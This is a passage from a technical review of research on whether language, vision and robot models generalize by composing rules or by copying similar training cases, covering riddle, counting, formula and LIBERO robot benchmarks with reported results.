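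Researchers still disagree about how much in-context learning and fine-tuning differ. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which language models generalized better on average from a prompt than from fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on statements like "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A", but it can do so when the statement is in the prompt. The paper also cites research that found the two kinds of learning to be more alike than they seem, and it notes that its experiments didn't cover other language models.

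These results don't contradict those of Chan and colleagues, who did not test what large language models learn through their weights. The two papers also use "better" in different senses, since a model can score higher on new facts without relying on fewer features. The 2022 finding that learning through weights favours rules is therefore good evidence about small transformers on clean inputs but weak evidence about a fine-tuned language model.

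### Comparison with the nearest familiar case

Another test is to build a system that actually copies and check whether the trained model does better. Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, made this comparison for a model that writes restaurant reviews. Each request specifies the sentiment, the writer's gender, the cuisine and the tense, which makes 40 possible combinations.

An encoder compresses each training review into a code of 128 numbers, and a language model learns to write the review from its code. A new request has no review to compress, so a small network trained only on the familiar combinations predicts the code from the four labels. The copying baseline replaces this prediction with the average code of the familiar combination that shares the most labels with the request.

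| Language model | Unseen combinations | Copying the nearest | Learned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 1 of 40 | 46.6% | 55.2% |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 20 of 40 | 53.3% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 1 of 40 | 66.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 20 of 40 | 64.0% | 69.5% |

The percentages show how often independent classifiers found the requested attributes in the reviews, averaged over the four attributes. Guessing would give 42.5%. On familiar combinations, where the baseline retrieves the right code, the two methods were within 1.3 points of each other. On new combinations, the learned network scored 2.6 to 9.5 points higher than the baseline, so it can't only be looking up the closest familiar one. The rows with 20 unseen combinations deserve more weight, since a single combination may be unusually easy or hard.

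A baseline that copies one neighbour is easy to beat, though, because even the nearest familiar combination has at least one wrong label. Averaging several neighbours could avoid this problem. The single held-out request was for a negative review of an American restaurant, by a man, in the present tense. Seven familiar combinations differ from it in one label. Six of them have the right sentiment, six the right gender and six the right tense. Three have the right cuisine, and each wrong cuisine occurs only once. An average of their seven codes might therefore express all four attributes correctly, so this test rules out copying but not blending.

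Bing and Shao also checked whether the labels contribute to the codes additively. Adding a separate contribution from each label accounted for 31.7% of the variation in GPT-2's codes and 47.6% in Llama's. Much of the remaining variation was between reviews with the same labels, which no prediction from labels could capture. When they replaced the learned network with a predictor that had explicit interaction terms, accuracy on Llama's 20 unseen combinations fell from 69.5% to 60.2%, which mildly supports the additive view.

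They also argue that the remaining variation can't come from interactions, because the four labels occur independently of one another in the data. This doesn't follow, because labels that occur independently can still interact in their effects. An engineer could test the cart equally often in all four situations, making floor and load independent, and still find that a load slows it more on a wet floor.

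### Distance from the training data

If models depend on similar cases, they should succeed more often on cases close to their training data. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Training Distribution* with transformers that write short formulas. A model received 1,000 input-output pairs and had to produce a formula that fitted them, using up to six operations such as addition, multiplication and sine. The researchers generated about 7 million formulas, so they knew exactly what each model had trained on. They measured the distance between two formulas both by the shape of their graphs and by the structure of the expressions.

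When the training and test formulas came from the same varied mixture, the solved problems were about as far from the nearest training formula as the unsolved ones. When the test formulas came from a different distribution, the solved problems were closer on average. Voigt and colleagues plot this difference but don't give its size. They interpret the models' success as a fuzzy kind of retrieval rather than composition from first principles.

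Distance may also be a sign of difficulty, because unusual formulas could be harder for any learner. Length doesn't seem to be the reason, since the models solved roughly the same proportion of formulas at every length. But the researchers didn't match solved and unsolved problems for other kinds of difficulty, so they showed only a correlation.

Another of their results makes the retrieval explanation less convincing. They trained models on the central 80% of formulas and tested them on the outer 20%, which lay further from the nearest training formula. When the outer formulas were chosen for their unusual graphs, the models solved 13.1% of problems on the first attempt, the same as in the central region. When they were chosen for their unusual structure, success fell from 18.8% in the central region to 13.0%. Distance evidently matters for a formula's structure but not for its graph. The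 arithmetic models failed in a similar way when a particular carrying step was missing from their training.

Most wrong answers were close to correct. Only 20 to 26 of every 1,000 problems failed because of invalid expressions, and the best wrong formula often had nearly the same graph as the right one. A model could make such errors by copying a familiar formula with a similar graph, or by building a new formula and getting one operation wrong. Checking whether the wrong formulas occur in the training data would help distinguish these explanations.

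In a second experiment, Voigt and colleagues kept only the shortest formula for each function. The best first-attempt success rate fell from 30.5% to 2.4%. Near-duplicates had probably helped a lot, but the researchers also cut the training set from a million formulas to 100,000, which would have lowered the scores anyway.

### How much each kind of test can establish

Researchers have run the simplest tests on models of every size, but most of the more revealing ones on small models or simple tasks.

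| Kind of test | Examples of models tested |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out combinations | All the kinds of model discussed so far, including large language models |
| Inspection of errors | Video generators, image networks, formula-writing transformers, and Llama-2-7B on base-9 sums |
| Outputs outside the trained range | Small transformers and other networks on strings of bits |
| Removal of neighbours | GPT-2, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on arithmetic, and residual networks on photographs |
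| Spread over repeated runs | GPT-2 and Llama-3 on mixed prompts, and Gemma 3 with built-in policies |
| Inspection of internal computation | Small transformers on modular addition, a small ReLU network on hidden groups, and Llama-3 on mixed prompts |

Accuracy alone can separate two explanations only if they make different predictions about which answers will be right. The partial-exposure test is designed so that their predictions differ. In the cart example, accuracy couldn't separate the explanations if the safe speed were 2 km/h, because every speed in the middle column of the first table would count as wrong.

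The errors are much more informative, and recording them takes little effort. Suppose the model that learns multiplication only from examples in which at least one number is 1 is asked for 3 × 4. Copying a neighbour gives 3 or 4, averaging the two gives 3.5, adding the numbers and subtracting 1, as the minimum-degree function does, gives 6, and the right rule gives 12. A single answer could still come from a model that has memorized only some combinations, so researchers need to check whether the same explanation fits the answers to many combinations.

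An output outside the trained range rules out averaging, as it did for the transformers that Abbe and colleagues studied. An output within the range doesn't establish averaging, because a model that partly memorizes can also stay within it. The test also requires outputs that lie on a scale, so it can't be applied to a classifier that only chooses between "dax" and "fep".

Removing a test case's neighbours from the training data and watching the effect shows what a model's answer depends on. But this usually removes some parts of the problem as well, like the pairings of tens digits in the square of sums that Hu and colleagues left out. A good control would remove the same number of cases containing the same parts, but further from the test case. Removing similar cases can also raise accuracy, as it did with the photographs of blond women, so researchers should measure any change in the answers,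 not just a drop in the score. A model whose answers don't change could still be using either a rule or a sum.

Repeated runs can mean asking one model many times or training many models, and the two measure different things. If a group of networks is right half the time, each network may be inconsistent, or half of them may always be right and the other half always wrong. In the blond-hair test, accuracy was 49.8% with a margin of 3.8 points over at most 30 networks. If half the networks had always been right and the rest always wrong, the margin would have been about 18 points or more, so the individual networks must have been right about some faces and wrong about others. The even split between labels in the experiments with prompts is harder to interpret. The transformer may have given each label a probability of one half every time, or it may have confidently predicted one label for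 half of the sequences and the other for the rest.

Inspecting the internal computation can in principle show which explanation is correct, as it did for the transformer that adds angles around a circle, but the results are easy to misread. Bing and Shao searched for codes that the system's internal classifiers would recognize as having all the requested attributes. They found such codes, but the reviews written from them matched only 41% to 47% of the requested attributes, about as many as guessing would, even for familiar combinations. These codes lay three to seven times further from the training codes than codes that worked. Penalizing that distance during the search raised accuracy to 57.5% for GPT-2 and 52.9% for Llama. An attribute that researchers can read from a model's internal activity may therefore have no effect on its output. To test for an effect, they have to change the activity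 and see whether the output changes too.

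## What current language, image and robot models do

A researcher who trains a small model can list every combination it has seen, but this is usually impossible for a large pretrained model. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes that outsiders cannot inspect the training data of the leading commercial language models.

Even when training data are public, it is hard to check whether they include a particular combination. *GenEval* (2023), a test of image generators, reports that Stable Diffusion could draw a dog with a potted plant, although a search of LAION-5B, the public collection that supplied most of its training data, found no such picture. The model may have drawn a combination it had never seen, but the search only ranks images by how well they match a description, so it could have missed a photograph with a dog in one corner and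 a plant in another.

Researchers can only infer that a combination is unseen by these models. They usually start with something so well known that the training data almost certainly contain it, such as a popular riddle or the number of legs on a dog, and change one detail. The altered version is probably new, although a model released after the test was published may have trained on it. Robot researchers can be somewhat more certain, because they often know all the demonstrations used in fine-tuning, though not necessarily everything the model learned before that.

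Most of these tests resemble the two-cell design with red balls and blue squares, because they use features that normally occur together, such as a riddle's wording and its trick, or a dog's outline and four legs. The tests therefore often can't distinguish copying from following one feature, but the errors can still show whether a model averages.

### Puzzles with one condition changed

Suppose two cars set off from cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130). If they drive away from each other instead, they never meet. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, on the second version, and it answered incorrectly.

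The benchmark RoR-Bench pairs 158 simple Chinese text puzzles with altered versions that look almost the same but need a different method. On average, the language models tested scored 52 percentage points lower on the altered puzzles. The score fell from 86% to 30% for o1 and from 86% to 23% for DeepSeek-R1, even though both models write out long reasoning before they answer.

Copying may not explain the whole drop. Thirty-two of the text puzzles have no solution, and some models recognized fewer than 10% of such cases. Models might fail these because they tend to offer a solution to any puzzle, familiar or not. But these puzzles make up only a fifth of the set, so they can account for at most about 20 points of the 52-point drop.

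Newer models still make this kind of mistake. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 popular riddles and on altered versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so the answer only requires counting days.

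| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models gave answers that assumed a trick that wasn't there. They may have copied the answer to the original riddle or applied a general approach to solving riddles. To test for memorization, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The more accurately a model continued a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A general tendency to assume tricks wouldn't obviously depend on memorizing the particular riddle, so this result favours copying as at least part of the explanation.

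However, the models used tricks in 82.7% of their answers to the original questions and 49.7% of their answers to the altered versions, so they often noticed the change rather than responding only to the question's form. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its approach in the large majority of cases. The researchers also ran all nine models without extended reasoning. Some of the altered questions are odd, because asking how something ordinary is possible can suggest a trick, but people mostly gave the plain answer to the same questions.

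High scores on unaltered puzzles can't show whether a model reasoned out the answers or remembered them. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on unaltered puzzles written by people. All but three of the 75 riddles in its main comparison were solved by at least one model.

*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) modified puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which a solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from example sentences. Three leading models sometimes gave answers that the modified examples no longer supported. These answers may have come from memorized solutions or from patterns in widely spoken languages, and the study doesn't distinguish between the two.

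### Whether written reasoning recombines steps

Zhao, Tan and colleagues avoided the problem of undisclosed data by training their own language models, with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, on strings of letters. The models learned two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places further along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. A task applies two operations in a row, and the model writes out the intermediate string before its answer, a simple form of chain-of-thought reasoning.

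Two choices for the first operation and two for the second make four tasks. Training on three of them and testing on the fourth gives the same layout as the cart's. The models got 100% right on the familiar tasks and 0.01% right on the new one.

Suppose a model must replace the letters of ABCD twice, a task missing from its training. The first replacement gives NOPQ and the second gives ABCD again. A model that has only seen a replacement followed by a move will write NOPQ correctly, then move the first letter to the end and answer OPQN. Zhao, Tan and colleagues found that the models did follow the most similar trained task in this way, with correct intermediate steps and wrong answers. These errors fit the idea that the models copied a procedure from training.

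In other runs, the models trained on one order of the two different operations and were tested on the reverse order. They wrote the steps in the trained order and still got every answer right, because the order doesn't affect the result. Scoring only the final answer would have hidden this copying.

They conclude that apparent reasoning can be a "mirage" that depends on closeness to the training data. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because in the example above, every training task that begins with a replacement continues with a move, so the model can complete these tasks without using the second instruction. When the missing task made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data, the models quickly learned it. The researchers also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on the same kinds of task and found similar trends.

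Zhao, Tan and colleagues also prove a theorem, but it doesn't establish that models must fail on new combinations. It puts an upper limit on the average error in a test:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term for sample size

where B is the largest possible error and Δ measures how much the training and test data differ, from 0 to 1. If a test contains only a combination absent from training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B. No error can exceed B anyway, so the theorem allows everything from complete failure to perfect success.

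Other researchers got nearly the opposite result with more operations and more varied training. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) trained models on operations such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. One operation appeared only in single-step tasks, while the others also appeared in longer sequences. The models still used that one operation accurately in nine-step test sequences. Models trained only on single steps did worse as the test sequences grew longer, much as in the earlier studies of separately learned skills.

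Writing out the steps was essential, as models that answered directly did poorly whichever operation the researchers held back. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that transformers generalize compositionally when their training data include chains of thought. For models that answer directly, *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* warns that many reported successes may come from benchmark design. These results are compatible if models learn to process each instruction separately only when their training data require it.

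### Pictures that contradict common knowledge

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, make a similar mistake when they count. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, showed five leading models pictures of birds with three legs, dogs with five legs and an Adidas logo with four stripes, as well as altered flags, chessboards and optical illusions. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but usually gave the familiar answer for the altered ones. Vo and colleagues saw similar behaviour in GPT-5 and Grok-4.

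*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found that GPT-5 has a very strong bias toward the familiar answer. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four.

| Models | Normal pictures, correct | Altered pictures, correct | Altered pictures, familiar answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading models of early 2025 | 100% | 17.05% | 75.7% |
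| GPT-5, counting questions | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.6% | 49.5% | 39.1% |

The rows use different pictures, so they don't measure progress. For example, Alzahrani and colleagues kept most counts small to avoid testing whether models can count high. Claude Sonnet 5 got 96.9% of the normal pictures right but only 47.5% of the altered ones. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, got 64.6% of the altered pictures right, and people got 97.5%.

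Averaging explains these errors poorly. A model that averaged the usual two ears with the four in the picture would answer three. In the second row of the table, only 0.4% of the answers were neither the correct number nor the usual one. When the 16 models in the third row answered freely instead of choosing from a list, about 14% of their answers were neither, so averaging could explain at most that share. The models mostly gave either the number in the picture or the usual one, which fits copying but also fits following the subject's general appearance and ignoring the feature to be counted.

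Models can also copy an answer from the surrounding image rather than from training. In one test, Vo and colleagues used grids they had invented, so the models couldn't have memorized them. Each cell contained circles or tally marks in numbers that followed a pattern, except for one cell. The models counted that cell correctly 22% of the time and gave the number that would have fit the pattern 43% of the time.

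Models do not always give the familiar answer when a picture contradicts it. *Seeing What Is Actually There* also included pictures from industry, and GPT-5 did better on the altered versions of these (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%). In *CounterCount*, the models gave the usual count for 73% of altered bugs but only 9% of altered buildings and furnishings in the housing category. They were also much more likely to overlook a missing part than an extra one. A rule that what a model knows always overrides what it sees wouldn't explain these differences.

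### Drawing unlikely combinations

Image generators can fail when a prompt combines familiar features in an unfamiliar way. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) lists prompts on which commercial generators failed, including a cup filled to the brim with coffee. When Vo and colleagues were making their test pictures, they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, and it often drew the usual four. This looks like copying, as when the small video generators turned red squares into red balls.

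Some generators make a different error, in which everything requested appears in the picture but not in the right place. *GenEval* reports that Stable Diffusion 2.1, when asked for two objects in different colours, tends to swap the colours, and sometimes puts one of the colours in the background. None of the explanations predicts this directly, because they all assume that the model links each feature to the right object.

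*Lost in Translation* (2024) examined pairings that rarely occur in photographs. It found more of them by asking a language model to suggest drinks in unlikely containers, such as red wine in a toolbox. Both things are familiar, but drinks are strongly associated with other containers. The dog with a potted plant may have been easier because no other object is strongly expected in the plant's place.

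Later image generators can draw some very unlikely subjects. Alzahrani and colleagues used Google's Nano-Banana to make pictures of giraffes with five heads and cars with six wheels. It first drew a normal subject and then edited it, which may be easier than drawing the whole picture at once. The researchers checked every picture by hand and had it redo the failures, so the collection doesn't show how reliably the generator makes such pictures.

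### Robots that repeat trained movements

Vision-language-action models control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Developers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, after fine-tuning them on demonstrations of the same tasks. Success rates above 90% are common, but the test scenes differ from the training scenes only by small changes in object positions.

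In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup and asked for the dressing, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it reached for the place where the bottle usually stood. It made nearly the same movement when the instruction was a string of random letters. It could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it failed when told in one instruction to do both in sequence. In some versions of the benchmark, the success rate fell to zero.

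Part of this evidence needs correcting. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) report in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that the published test code gave robots the original instruction even in tests that were supposed to change it. A robot could therefore follow the instruction it received and still be marked as failing. The error did not affect the tests that moved objects.

After fixing it, Chen and colleagues tested two models, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7. Across four groups of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 92% to 99% of familiar tasks, 11% to 53% of tasks with a new goal, and 9% to 47% of tasks with swapped objects. The models did much better on unseen combinations where copying the trained movement still worked. For example, π0.5 succeeded in at least 89% of tasks with objects of unfamiliar appearance in three of the four groups, and in 67% in the other.

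Chen and colleagues then examined what π0.5 did in 381 altered tasks.

| Behaviour | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated the original task, or nearly | 200 |
| Carried out another trained task | 59 |
| Joined parts of different tasks | 5 |
| Carried out the new task, or nearly | 101 |
| Made no coherent movement | 16 |

Two mild changes, moving the target by 10 cm and rewording the description of its location, accounted for 72 of the 101 successes. In the 291 runs with other changes, the robot did what the new task required only 10% of the time. Averaging is evidently rare, since even the five mixed runs joined segments of familiar movements one after another. Familiar movements were even more common in GR00T-N1.7, at 73% of runs.

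The robot selected the wrong target but still adjusted its movement to what the camera showed, rather than just repeating a fixed path. In nine runs, the researchers swapped two objects and then moved the one now in the usual place another 10 cm. The robot followed this object to its new position every time, although the instruction named the other one. This is close to selecting a policy, as in the agents that ran past the coin.

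π0.5 seems to select a policy using a similarity function that the researchers could partly measure. They examined 45 runs in which it responded to a new instruction by carrying out a trained task instead, and compared its internal state for the new instruction with its states for ten trained instructions. In 34 runs, the closest state belonged to the task it carried out. Similarity between the words of the instructions identified that task in only 22. When the researchers replaced the internal state with one from another task, the arm ended nearer to that task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of the 200 control runs. The robot never completed the other task, so the replacement changed its target without transferring the whole skill.

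### Whether the scene or the instruction decides

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept the trained scenes but gave the robot new instructions that it could carry out there. π0.5 followed the scene more than the instruction. On average, it completed the new task in 13.2% of runs and the trained one in 60.9%. With no instruction, it still completed 51.7% of the trained tasks.

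The same study provides good evidence against averaging. Fang and colleagues recorded where π0.5 tried to grasp in 50 runs with the same new instruction. Its attempts clustered around the requested object and the object from the trained task. If the model had been averaging, it would have reached for the empty space between them.

An experiment in *LangForce* (2026) helps explain why the scene has priority. It compared a robot model trained with instructions to one trained without them. The first succeeded in 47.8% of runs and the second in 44.6%, so a model could nearly always infer the task from the scene alone. Training therefore put little pressure on the first model to use the instruction.

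When different tasks share a scene, π0.5 does use the instruction. In one group of ten LIBERO tasks, all set in the same scene, only the instruction distinguishes the tasks. Without an instruction, π0.5 succeeded only 10.2% of the time on this group, and a new instruction often made it carry out a different trained task. Its behavior thus depends on the feature that identified the task in training, just as the language model's choice between mood and confidence depended on how the training data paired them.

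Chen and colleagues improved the robots by breaking this pairing. They added demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements in different scenes, and trained on the matching examples together. With swapped objects, average success rose from 36% to 59%. On a real robot arm, success at untrained positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40, with 400 demonstrations in both cases. As in the studies of coverage, adding variety helped when adding more of the same data had not. Increasing the original data from 25% to 100% had left success with swapped objects and new goals at least 34 percentage points below success on familiar tasks.

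Variety has to be visible to the model, however. In an early attempt, the researchers mirrored the scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the camera images looking much the same. Success on familiar tasks dropped from 94% to 24%. The instruction alone no longer determined the correct movement, and the model had no clear way to tell which one to use.

### Inattention, strong expectations or inability

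One objection to these tests is that they rely on trick questions and don't measure what the models can do. A person who reads an altered riddle quickly may also answer the famous version. A model may reasonably treat a small change as a typing error, or expect a dog in a photograph to have four legs, since nearly all do.

Strong expectations can lead even a model with accurate vision to give the familiar answer. Suppose one pictured dog in 1,000 has five legs and the rest have four, and a model mistakes four for five or five for four 5% of the time. Among 100,000 pictures, it would correctly count five legs on 95 dogs and mistakenly count five on 4,995. Only about 2% of the dogs it counted as five-legged would have five legs, so answering "four" even for those dogs would be right more often. Vo and colleagues found some support for this account. A simple classifier could identify the altered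 number of legs from the models' image-processing components with 95% accuracy, although the models almost never reported it.

But a model should change its expectations when told that the pictures may be altered. If half the dogs in the example had five legs, a reading of five would be right 95% of the time. Alzahrani and colleagues told their models that some images were altered and that they should count only what they saw. Average accuracy rose by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Yan, Xu and colleagues told models that the questions in their text puzzles were correct and should be taken literally. The average drop in score shrank from 52 to 47 points. But some models then became too literal, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original puzzles fell from 82% to 44%.

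More reasoning gives modest gains at best. It raised accuracy on altered pictures by 3.8 points in the four models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested with it. In the models that Vo and colleagues examined, accuracy rose with reasoning length to about 40%, then fell. On the altered text puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% with extended reasoning and 27% without it.

Removing the familiar cue works better than a warning. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their pictures, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38% and the share of familiar answers fell from 76% to 35%. When Fang and colleagues removed the object used in the trained task, the average success rate of three robot models on new instructions rose from 20% to 40%. The familiar cue had evidently lowered the models' scores, so the original tests understated what they could do.

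The instruction's influence can also be amplified directly. Fang and colleagues calculated one movement with the instruction and another from the scene alone, then combined them:

movement = scene alone + ω × (with instruction − scene alone)

Setting ω above 1 amplifies the instruction's effect. With a separate model supplying the scene-only movement, π0.5's success rate on new instructions rose from 13.2% to 21.7%. The instruction was already having an effect, but often too small to change what the robot did. The robot still failed most new tasks, so the instruction's weak influence can't be the only problem.
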